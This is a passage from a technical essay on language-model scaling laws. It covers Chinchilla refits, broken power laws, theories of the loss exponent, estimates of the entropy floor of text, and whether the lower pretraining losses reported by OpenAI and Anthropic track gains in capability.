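| Both inputs × 10 (compute × 100) | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Both inputs × 100 (compute × 10,000) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

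All three fits put Chinchilla's loss near 1.95, but further scaling could remove about 0.25 of that under the published constants and only 0.16 under the refit. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published fit predicts a loss slightly below the minimum possible under the refit. The fits can give similar losses for today's models and different ones for future models because, over a limited range, a low minimum with slow progress towards it produces nearly the same curve as a higher minimum with faster progress.

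The refit matches the data better than the original fit, with smaller errors on 90% of the reconstructed runs. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors has confirmed that the team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the search for the best constants stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 introduced a further error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The early stop also explains why the published uncertainties were so small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals so narrow would need over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

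The 1.82 estimate is not settled, however. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little data and unusually high losses, and including them raises the floor to 1.89. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how the fit responds to deliberate changes in the parameter counts. Shifting every model's count by up to about 40 million in either direction produced floors from 1.57 to 1.90 and values of the exponent α from 0.20 to 0.48.

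The advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens is more robust. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the models' listed dimensions, but the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used. Even this ratio becomes uncertain when extrapolated far beyond the data. At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

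There is also some doubt about the formula itself. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a neural network to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, and its squared error on held-out runs was about half the formula's. When they fitted a separate data curve for each model size, the exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula assumes a single value. The best-fitting constants also changed with the range of runs included. Hoffmann and colleagues had earlier fitted straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and found that the lines had different slopes. They left this curvature for future work.

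The formula is still useful because its errors within the tested range are small. A flexible fit would forecast poorly, because nothing constrains it outside the data. But even if the formula is exactly right, the runs don't determine its constants precisely enough to forecast across a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

### Breaks that earlier data may not reveal

So far the curve has kept one shape throughout. Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted curves made of several power laws, joined by bends that they call breaks. With one break, the formula is

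L(x) = E + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f).

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as the amount of data, and the break is at x = d. The exponent is c₀ well below d, where the large bracket is almost exactly 1, and c₀ + c₁ well above d. A smaller f makes the change more sudden.

Suppose that c₀ is 0.05, c₁ is −0.04 and f is 0.1, so that progress slows to a fifth of its old rate within a factor of about two around the break. At half the break point, the break changes the reducible loss by only about four parts in a million. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so nobody could detect the break from there. Someone extrapolating from those runs would expect the next tenfold increase in scale after the break to cut the reducible loss by 11%, but it would cut it by only about 2%.

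Caballero and colleagues give the example of a model learning to add four-digit numbers. Its scaling curve breaks at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when they included runs with at least 720. When a break is sharp enough, even infinitely many runs at smaller scales would not allow a perfect forecast. Points from before a break often do not improve a forecast made after it.

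In that example the curve became steeper, so a forecast from the early runs would have been too pessimistic. Unseen breaks therefore make forecasts uncertain in both directions and are not an argument for a plateau. Kaplan and colleagues' own data contain a visible lump where the best networks change from one layer to two, and they excluded the one-layer networks from their fit. The lump was easy to recognise because they had plenty of runs on both sides of it.

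Ordinary power laws can't represent such changes. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many real curves start flat and only later begin to fall, and that most extrapolation methods return a single curve. A single curve gives a forecaster no indication of how wrong it might be.

### Three explanations of the power law

If researchers knew why the loss follows a power law, they would know what has to run out before it stops doing so, which they can't learn from more data points. They have focused mostly on three kinds of explanation.

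The first, which Sharma and Kaplan worked out, uses the geometry of the data. Suppose the inputs are described by thousands of numbers but vary in only d independent ways, so they lie on a d-dimensional surface. A network with more parameters can divide this surface into smaller patches and fit a simple function on each. With N patches, the width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece to a smoothly curved target, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The loss above the floor therefore falls as N^(−4/d). On a two-dimensional surface, four times as many patches halve the width, quarter the error and cut this loss to a sixteenth. A similar argument works for data, with the distance between neighbouring examples in place of patch width.

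In this picture, the line stays straight until it reaches the floor, unless the data have a different number of dimensions at finer scales. The cleanest tests used small networks and artificial data with a known d. For language, the prediction is hard even to state. An exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions and an exponent of 0.076 about 53, but Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious surface to lie on.

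Michaud and colleagues proposed the second explanation, in which a model learns many separate skills, or pieces of knowledge, some of which are needed much more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and the model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining loss is the sum of the frequencies of the skills it hasn't learned, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).

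For data, suppose that a skill must appear a certain number of times in the training data for the model to learn it. With D tokens, the model then learns about D^(1/(1+α)) skills, and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). This simple version of the theory therefore predicts that the data exponent will be smaller than the parameter exponent, α. With Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34, the predicted data exponent is 0.25, not far from their fitted β of 0.28. The refit, which corrected a fitting error, removed most of this agreement, because its α of 0.35 predicts 0.26 but its fitted β is 0.37.

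If this theory is right, the power law ends when the model runs out of skills to learn, and it bends where the frequencies of rare skills follow a different pattern from those of common ones. Training runs that have reached only the common skills can't show where the bend is. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of many small puzzles and on published language models with up to several billion parameters. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) notes that others have since proved that the mechanism works in several simplified settings.

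The third explanation starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in an m-dimensional space, where m is the network's width. If there are more than m features, their directions must overlap, and using one feature slightly disturbs the others. For two random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes the loss above the floor fall as 1/m, even if feature frequencies don't follow a power law.

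If depth grows in step with width m, Kaplan and colleagues' count of 12 × layers × width² means that the number of parameters N grows as m³. Loss that falls as 1/m then falls as N^(−1/3), which is surprisingly close to the exponent of 0.34 or 0.35 in both Chinchilla fits. Liu and colleagues worked mostly with a toy model, though they also checked published language models. Adding width should stop helping once the network is wide enough to give every feature its own direction, but nobody knows how many features language has. The theory also explains little about the data term.

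### Power laws without power laws in the data

Many researchers have suspected that the loss follows power laws because language is full of them. Word frequency is the best-known example. To test this, Barkeshli and colleagues created data without power laws.

Researchers drew a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each next link with equal probability. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in a sequence, treating each point as a token. Although no point was much more common than any other, the loss still fell as a power law in both parameters and data. Exponential curves fit worse, with squared errors about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data.

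They then made the data more like language in stages. The simplest version used only the probabilities of one real word piece following another. The later stages used text written by a one-layer transformer, then text written by a two-layer one, and finally real web pages. The average parameter exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.55 and then to 0.50, where it stayed for real text. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41.

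Sampling error may be part of the explanation. Estimating the probabilities of the next step just by counting gives an excess loss that shrinks as 1/D. But sampling error can't be the full explanation, because the measured data exponent for the random walks was about 0.75, not 1. It also doesn't explain the effect of model size.

The experiment makes extrapolation harder to justify. If scaling follows a power law whether or not the data contains one, a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence about which mechanism is at work. The mechanisms end in different places, so we can't tell from the line where it will end. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that perfect tuning at every model size might remove the power law in parameters, because small networks often fail because of poor training rather than lack of capacity. Their transformers had two or four layers and handled sequences of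 50 or 100 tokens, so it isn't clear how much carries over to large models. The exponents also depended more on careful tuning for random walks than for real text.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta and colleagues took the opposite approach and measured real text. Their theory covers the case where only data are scarce, and it has three steps:

1. The statistical link between two tokens gets weaker as the distance n between them grows, roughly as n^(−b). In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of a size proportional to 1/√D. A model can therefore detect real links only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2b)).
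2. The uncertainty about the next token falls as a predictor uses more of the preceding text. With n earlier tokens, the part that can still be removed is proportional to n^(−g).
3. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the detectable distance, that distance alone sets the loss. Combining the first two steps, the loss above the floor falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are b = 0.88 and g = 0.325, which give a predicted exponent of 0.325 / 1.76 ≈ 0.185. With 100 times as much text, a model should be able to use context about 14 times further back, and its excess loss should fall to 43% of its previous value. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

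They then trained small transformers of two common designs on TinyStories and of one design on Wikipedia. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error for all 8 points they used on Wikipedia and for up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories. They adjusted no constants to make the learning curves match, which makes this theory a better quantitative account than the others. However, nobody can count g directly from text, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. Estimates from models of quite different designs agreed, which suggests that g is a property of the text.

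This theory can also predict a break. In the Wikipedia articles, the links between tokens weaken at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond that. The exponent should therefore change once a model has enough data to use context from more than about 32 tokens back. Progress should stop when the detectable distance reaches the maximum length of text the model can process. In the experiments that distance was only a few tens of tokens, whereas today's leading models accept 100,000 or more and train on trillions of tokens. It is unknown whether the same mechanism still limits them. Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted g without subtracting a floor, so their results don't help locate one.

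Another theory, from *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), changes the formula so that only the larger of the parameter and data terms counts, on top of a floor set by the uncertainty that the input leaves unresolved. The refit puts Chinchilla's parameter term at 0.082 and its data term at 0.075. Under the usual formula, which sums the two terms, adding parameters alone could eventually remove the whole 0.082. Under Majumdar's, adding parameters would stop helping once the model had grown by about a quarter and the parameter term had fallen to 0.075. Only more data would then restart progress. A plateau could therefore mean only that the model needs more parameters or more data. The derivation assumes that the dependence between parts of a task's output follows a power law, and the support so far is mathematical, with two numerical illustrations.

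### Changing the exponent

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports designs that make the scaling curve steeper. Most researchers have believed, roughly, that changes to the transformer can only lower the curve, which would be true if the text alone set the exponent. The most successful change was to add layers partway through training. At 10²⁰ FLOP a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP it needed an estimated 1.8 times as much.

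This means we can't infer the limits of transformers in general from a scaling exponent measured on one design. The result doesn't directly contradict Cagnetta and colleagues, because they studied scarce data with ample compute, while Chen and colleagues varied the compute and let the amount of data grow with it.

They also tested extrapolation directly by training a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times as much compute as the largest run in their fit. Its loss matched the predicted curve. They project that the advantage over a standard transformer will reach 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is more than 8,000 times the compute of the test run, so the successful eightfold extrapolation gives little support for the projection.

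## The lowest loss that any model could reach

A better design can make the loss fall faster, but no design can reduce the average loss on new text below the unpredictability of the text. If the best models were already near that limit, scaling could reduce the loss only a little further. Nobody can measure the limit directly, and the uncertainty in the published estimates is larger than the gap that seems to remain between the best models and the limit.

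### Why a model's loss can't reveal the floor

Suppose that after a certain sentence opening, writers continue with "tea" three quarters of the time and "coffee" one quarter. A predictor that uses exactly these probabilities has an average penalty of

0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits.

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, and equals 0.69 in natural logarithms. Suppose the next word is "tea" three-quarters of the time and one other word the rest of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average loss of 1.00 bits, and an overconfident one that gives "tea" 0.9 averages 0.94. No choice of probabilities gets below 0.81, which is the entropy of the next word.

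The entropy rate extends this to a whole body of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the uncertainty about the next token given the tokens before it. Strictly, the predictor can use an unlimited number of earlier tokens. The irreducible loss in a real test is the same average uncertainty, but given only the earlier text that the model receives. An ideal predictor can ignore text that doesn't help, so extra context either lowers the irreducible loss or leaves it unchanged.

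For any model,

loss = entropy + divergence,

where the divergence is the average extra penalty for using the wrong probabilities. Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, describes it as roughly how much the machine differs from the human writer per token. It is never negative, so a model's loss is always an upper bound on the entropy. But a test gives only the sum. A loss of 0.60 bits per character might consist of 0.59 of entropy and 0.01 of divergence, or of 0.30 of each. The bound also holds only for unseen text, since a model that has memorised a page can predict it better than the floor allows.

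A model's own confidence doesn't help us estimate the lowest reachable loss. If a model is calibrated, so that its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, its average stated uncertainty equals its loss. But Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the context, by assigning each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

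The loss could also stop falling while it is still well above the entropy. A web page might list 600-digit numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so their entropy is zero, but a model could predict them only by factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, grants that scaling might stop reducing the loss in this way, when the only patterns left are too hard for the models. A curve that had levelled off for this reason would look like one that had reached the entropy. The constant E in a fitted law therefore estimates where the loss stops falling for one training recipe, which may be above the entropy.

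### How far back English helps

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text from the previous N. His results imply an entropy of about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, recount that Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at around 100 characters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a continuing decline in proportion to 1/√N.

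If Hilberg's reading is right, going from 100 to 10,000 characters of context would cut the entropy per character to a tenth. A text 100 times as long would contain only 10 times as much information, and the entropy rate, which is the entropy per character with unlimited context, would be zero. Guessing games covered only fairly short contexts, so their results couldn't show which of the two readings was right.

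Scheibner and colleagues replayed the game with four transformers in place of people. Three were the public models OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and they trained the fourth themselves, with 1.7 billion parameters and at least 100 times less data. The texts came from nine collections, including web pages (C4), Wikipedia, BBC news, narratives and poetry. For the main comparison, each model read up to 4,096 tokens (2,048 for their own model) of each of 30,000 long web pages. They recorded the average penalty at every position, which they call the code length because it is also the number of bits a compression program would need if it used the model's predictions.

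At 100 characters of context, the code lengths on web pages lay within Shannon's bounds. They were still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The decline was much slower than short contexts would suggest, but it is consistent with Hilberg's idea that the entropy eventually vanishes. About half of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that became almost certain, and the rest from slightly better predictions of the other tokens. Poetry was harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and its code length did seem to level off.

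Scheibner and colleagues also checked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance, and found weak statistical links across thousands of characters. In C4, a tenfold increase in distance weakened these links by only about a quarter. In Wikipedia, the links were weaker and dropped off faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

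Together, these results make a plateau at 100 characters very unlikely for web text. They also mean that a model's floor depends on how much text it can read at once. A model with 100,000 tokens of context probably has a lower floor than one with 500 characters, so developers may be able to lower the floor just by lengthening the context.

But the results don't show where the decline ends. Code length is only an upper bound on the text's entropy, and how fast it falls with longer context depends partly on the model. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its code length soon settled near its final value at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones. A better-trained model might therefore show a steeper decline. An ideal predictor might instead show a shallower one, if it needed only 500 characters to work out what a weaker model learns from 5,000.

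Position in the text is another complication. On the web pages, the tokens with the most context were also the furthest into the page, so some of the decline could come from pages getting more repetitive towards the end. That can't explain all of it, because many of the Wikipedia samples started partway through an article and the code length still fell. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether the plateau for poetry comes from the poems themselves or from how the models were trained.

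Even much longer texts might not be enough to determine the limit. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, leaves open whether the entropy rate is above zero. The total entropy of a passage can be written as the entropy rate times the passage's length, plus a term that grows more slowly. Tanaka-Ishii analysed repeated passages in whole novels but left the first term out of the fits, because the two terms couldn't be reliably separated at the lengths available. In one novel of 586,533 characters, repeated passages reached only about 60 characters.

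### Attempts to put a number on it

In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) consider it computationally infeasible at present to find the lowest possible loss by training ever larger models until the loss stops falling. They cite losses of 0.55 bits per byte for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for Llama 3.1 405B on excerpts from the Pile, a mixed collection of text. (In plain English text, a byte is one character.) These scores are good, but they are only upper bounds on the lowest possible loss.

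Their alternative lets one network, the encoder, read the whole passage in advance and compress it into a short code. A second network then predicts each token from the code and the earlier tokens. The entropy estimate is the size of the code plus the penalties for the second network's predictions. If the size of the code weren't counted, the encoder could put the whole passage in the code and the estimate would be too low.

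Badger and Neligeorge tried this with networks of 75 to 250 million parameters. After 32.8 billion training tokens, the total on full-length passages was about 2.64 per token in natural logarithms, compared with 2.55 for an ordinary transformer. The new design was improving faster, and they predicted it would overtake the transformer at around 46 billion tokens.

They also predicted, with less confidence, that the remaining penalties would need at least 300 billion tokens to fall close to zero. Penalties that small seem very unlikely with any amount of training. The code holds 512 bits for 1,024 tokens, or about 0.13 bits per byte, so English would have to be about four times as predictable as the best scores on the Pile suggest. The improvement almost certainly slows down before that point. Badger and Neligeorge don't give a figure for the floor.

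Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor on loss by extrapolating the losses of public models. They were studying ensembles, which are groups of models that pool their predictions, and subtracted the floor from each model's loss to measure how much of the avoidable part pooling removes. The table gives their results in bits per byte.

| Text and maximum context | Extrapolated floor | Lowest measured loss |
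| --- | --- | --- |
| Educational web pages, 512 bytes | 0.593 | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) |
| Web pages from August 2026, 1,024 tokens | 0.458 (range 0.375 to 0.508) | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |
| C4 web pages from 2019, 1,024 tokens | 0.630 | 0.602 (GLM-4.5-Base) |

Taken at face value, the first row means that Kimi-K2-Base's loss could fall by only another 7%. The second row shows how uncertain that figure is. To get the range, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried many candidate floors, refitted the other constants for each one, and kept every floor that fitted nearly as well as the best. Some of these floors were higher than a loss that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has already reached, which is impossible for a true floor, so they cut the range off at that loss. The remaining range allows anything from no further improvement to a 22% reduction. It also assumes that the formula is right, but they tried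 two formulas for how loss approaches the floor, and neither was consistently better at predicting the losses of models left out of the fit.

In the third row, GLM-4.5-Base and DeepSeek-V3-Base both had a lower loss than the supposed floor. Either the extrapolation was wrong or the models' training data included some of the 2019 pages.

The kind of text matters at least as much as the fit. Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.69 on the C4 pages and 0.57 on the 2026 pages, a difference about five times the estimated gap between the best model and the floor in the second row. Fiction is even harder to predict. Zhong and colleagues measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character, for Llama-3.3-70B on stories from Reddit. The ranking of models can also change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base beats Kimi-K2-Base on the 2026 pages but does worse in the 512-byte test, scoring 0.682 against Kimi's 0.638.

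That test also limits the model to fewer than 100 words of context, so 0.593 is a floor for guessing from a short excerpt. If Scheibner and colleagues are right about the decline, the floor for models that read whole books must be lower.

Different models can converge on the same loss without reaching the floor, because they can make the same mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked at three models with 9.7 billion parameters that differed only in their random seeds. They estimate that, if the floor is at DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss, pooling many such models would remove only about 14% of the avoidable loss, because the models share the other 86%.

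An estimate that didn't rely on extrapolated losses would be more convincing, and Zhong and colleagues offer something close to one. They treat a story as a tree, in which the text splits into up to four chunks, each chunk splits again, and so on down to single tokens. If every way of splitting is equally likely, the uncertainty about the tree is about 2.5 per token, close to the 2.56 they measured on the Reddit stories. This may be a coincidence, because the tree doesn't specify which words fill it, and they chose four chunks partly because four best matched how language models divided the stories. If a model reached a loss well below 2.5 on the same stories, that would show that this number isn't a floor.

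### Does a small gap mean that little is left to learn?

If the central estimate for the 2026 web pages is right, the best model is only 0.024 bits per byte above the floor. Over a novel of 500,000 characters, this small gap adds up to about 12,000 bits, as much information as the answers to 12,000 yes-or-no questions with even odds. The loss doesn't measure whether any of that information is important.

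The essayist Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the last reductions in loss are the most important ones. A model makes its largest gains early in training, from crude patterns. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers its loss from 8 bits per character to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Later lessons are harder but hardly change the average. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model with no grasp of gendered pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character. Noticing that someone who has died shouldn't still be alive ten sentences later lowers the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

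The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a small gap in loss doesn't imply that a model is missing only a little knowledge. A gap of 0.024 is large enough to include a mistake like the one about Janelle in every sentence. But it could equally consist of errors in predicting street addresses, rare surnames and the conventions of particular websites. Gwern's argument shows that the last reductions in loss are large enough to include deep knowledge, but not that deep knowledge makes up most of them.

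Gwern also argued that a model scoring below the human level of about 0.7 bits per character could take over any kind of writing job. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.54 on the Pile but was nowhere near that good. The comparison is loose because people were tested on different text. Still, a plausible explanation is that models memorize far more names, phrases and facts than any person, which lowers their average loss enough to hide weaker reasoning. If so, a low loss doesn't guarantee understanding, though Gwern could reply that understanding would come from reducing the remaining loss.

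Gwern lists other reasons for doubt, for example that teaching a model to reason might take more text than exists. nost reverses the argument, saying that if the abilities we care about depend on the last tiny reduction in loss, models may need an absurd amount of scaling to get there, and the improvement might be too small to detect with any ordinary test set. Halving both the parameter term and the data term in the Chinchilla fits takes about 90 times as much compute under the published constants and about 50 times under the refit. The next halving multiplies compute by the same factor again. The last reductions in loss could therefore be the most valuable and also require the most compute, in which case progress would stop for practical reasons while models still had important things to learn.

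Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain a reference model was about them, and compared models of different sizes on the same tokens. As the models grew, their disagreements shrank quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones, so hard tokens made up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. That partly fits Gwern's picture, but a token can be hard because it takes reasoning or because it is random, like a phone number, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two.

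Texts with a known answer would help separate a model's errors from the unpredictability of the text itself. In a correct worked calculation, the final result follows from the earlier steps, so almost all the loss on that result is due to the model's errors. Researchers could take two models near the supposed floor and measure how much of the difference in their loss comes from such results and how much from names and numbers that nobody could infer. If it came mostly from the names and numbers, the last reductions in loss would mostly reflect learning trivia.

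The strongest evidence would come if someone named an ability and a loss in advance, and a model then gained that ability at about that loss without any change in its post-training. Without such a prediction, almost any new ability can be fitted to the argument afterwards. OpenAI, which doesn't know where its own floor is, has named a loss at which it expects new abilities, but not the abilities themselves. Thezvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said of the company's loss chart that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would appear at which loss.

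## Whether lower loss brings greater ability

Forecasting loss is useful only if lower loss makes models more capable. The weaker version of this premise is that if two models get the same post-training, the one with the lower loss will usually be more capable. The stronger version is that loss alone is a good guide to what the finished system can do. Laboratories rarely publish the numbers needed to test either version, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026.

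### OpenAI's loss series

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models (the models as they are after pretraining) going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI reports losses on held-out internal code because its researchers rely on that test most when judging pretraining. Pachocki grants that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

The table covers eight models. The values for the first two come from OpenAI's own text, and the rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's reply. The last column gives the finished model's score on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

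| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a rate four to ten times as fast. The drop from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 took about 19 months, but would have taken more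 than six years at the old rate.

The differences look tiny. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token is about 41% at a loss of 0.902 and about 47% at 0.761.

OpenAI matches points on the curve to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, which led to the later reasoning models. Models with a loss below 0.8 had what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and then they came one after another.

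thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, since nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period. The model at 0.76 presumably had newer post-training than its predecessors as well as a lower loss. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to give an older base model the new post-training and try the same problems again.

If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will drop from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in four. OpenAI would then be in the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

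Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure: different laboratories' losses are hard to compare, predicting the next token isn't a task anyone cares about for its own sake, the lowest achievable loss is unknown, and loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning. The last weakness is the strongest objection to the ambitious version of the premise, because it means two systems with the same loss can differ enormously in ability.

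### Whether the acceleration is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi, who reports this, thinks it is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. A small test set alone probably wouldn't distort the curve, because every model is tested on the same text. The distortion would have to come from something that affects older and newer models differently.

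One candidate is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI roughly doubled the tokenizer's vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has a loss per token about 5% higher, because the same total penalty is shared among fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and part of the flat stretch would be due to the new tokenizer rather than a lack of improvement. However, this change happened in 2024, so it can't explain a drop in 2026.

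Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's models wrote some of the code, and newer models might predict it easily just because it resembles their training text. Nobody outside the company can check this.

Microsoft's result makes any explanation that relies on OpenAI's private data less likely, because Microsoft presumably didn't train on OpenAI's internal code. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819. That is close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4's 0.91.

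Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026. They were measured on different text from OpenAI's, so only the trends can be compared. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 in February 2025, a fall of about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, the loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.225 for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR considers this acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never gone flat.

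The drop in 2026 is therefore probably real, but the factor of seven is less certain because it depends on how flat the earlier stretch was.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a far better guide to ability than training compute, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains. But he objects that loss can't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

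The table above contains his best evidence. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. o3's loss is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but its score is 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

AECI is Anthropic's own index, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes it from the public leaderboard. The comparison doesn't depend on which index is used, because Epoch AI's public version puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available form. This makes comparisons between the two companies unfair but doesn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's models.

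These figures show that lower loss does not always bring greater ability. Ranking the models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 above o3, which is wrong by a wide margin.

Kaplan's pairs don't refute the modest version of the claim, because the models in each pair differ mainly in their post-training. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, but did not train GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 this way. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is therefore fairer. Between these two, the loss falls from 0.904 to 0.876 and the ECI rises by 10 points, which corresponded to roughly two doublings of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. Lower loss seems to have helped, although GPT-4.5 was also the newer model and may have had better post-training.

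Anthropic's recent models are a larger sample, and all of them have had extensive reinforcement learning. The table orders them by loss.

| Claude model | Loss on Anthropic's text | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
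| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

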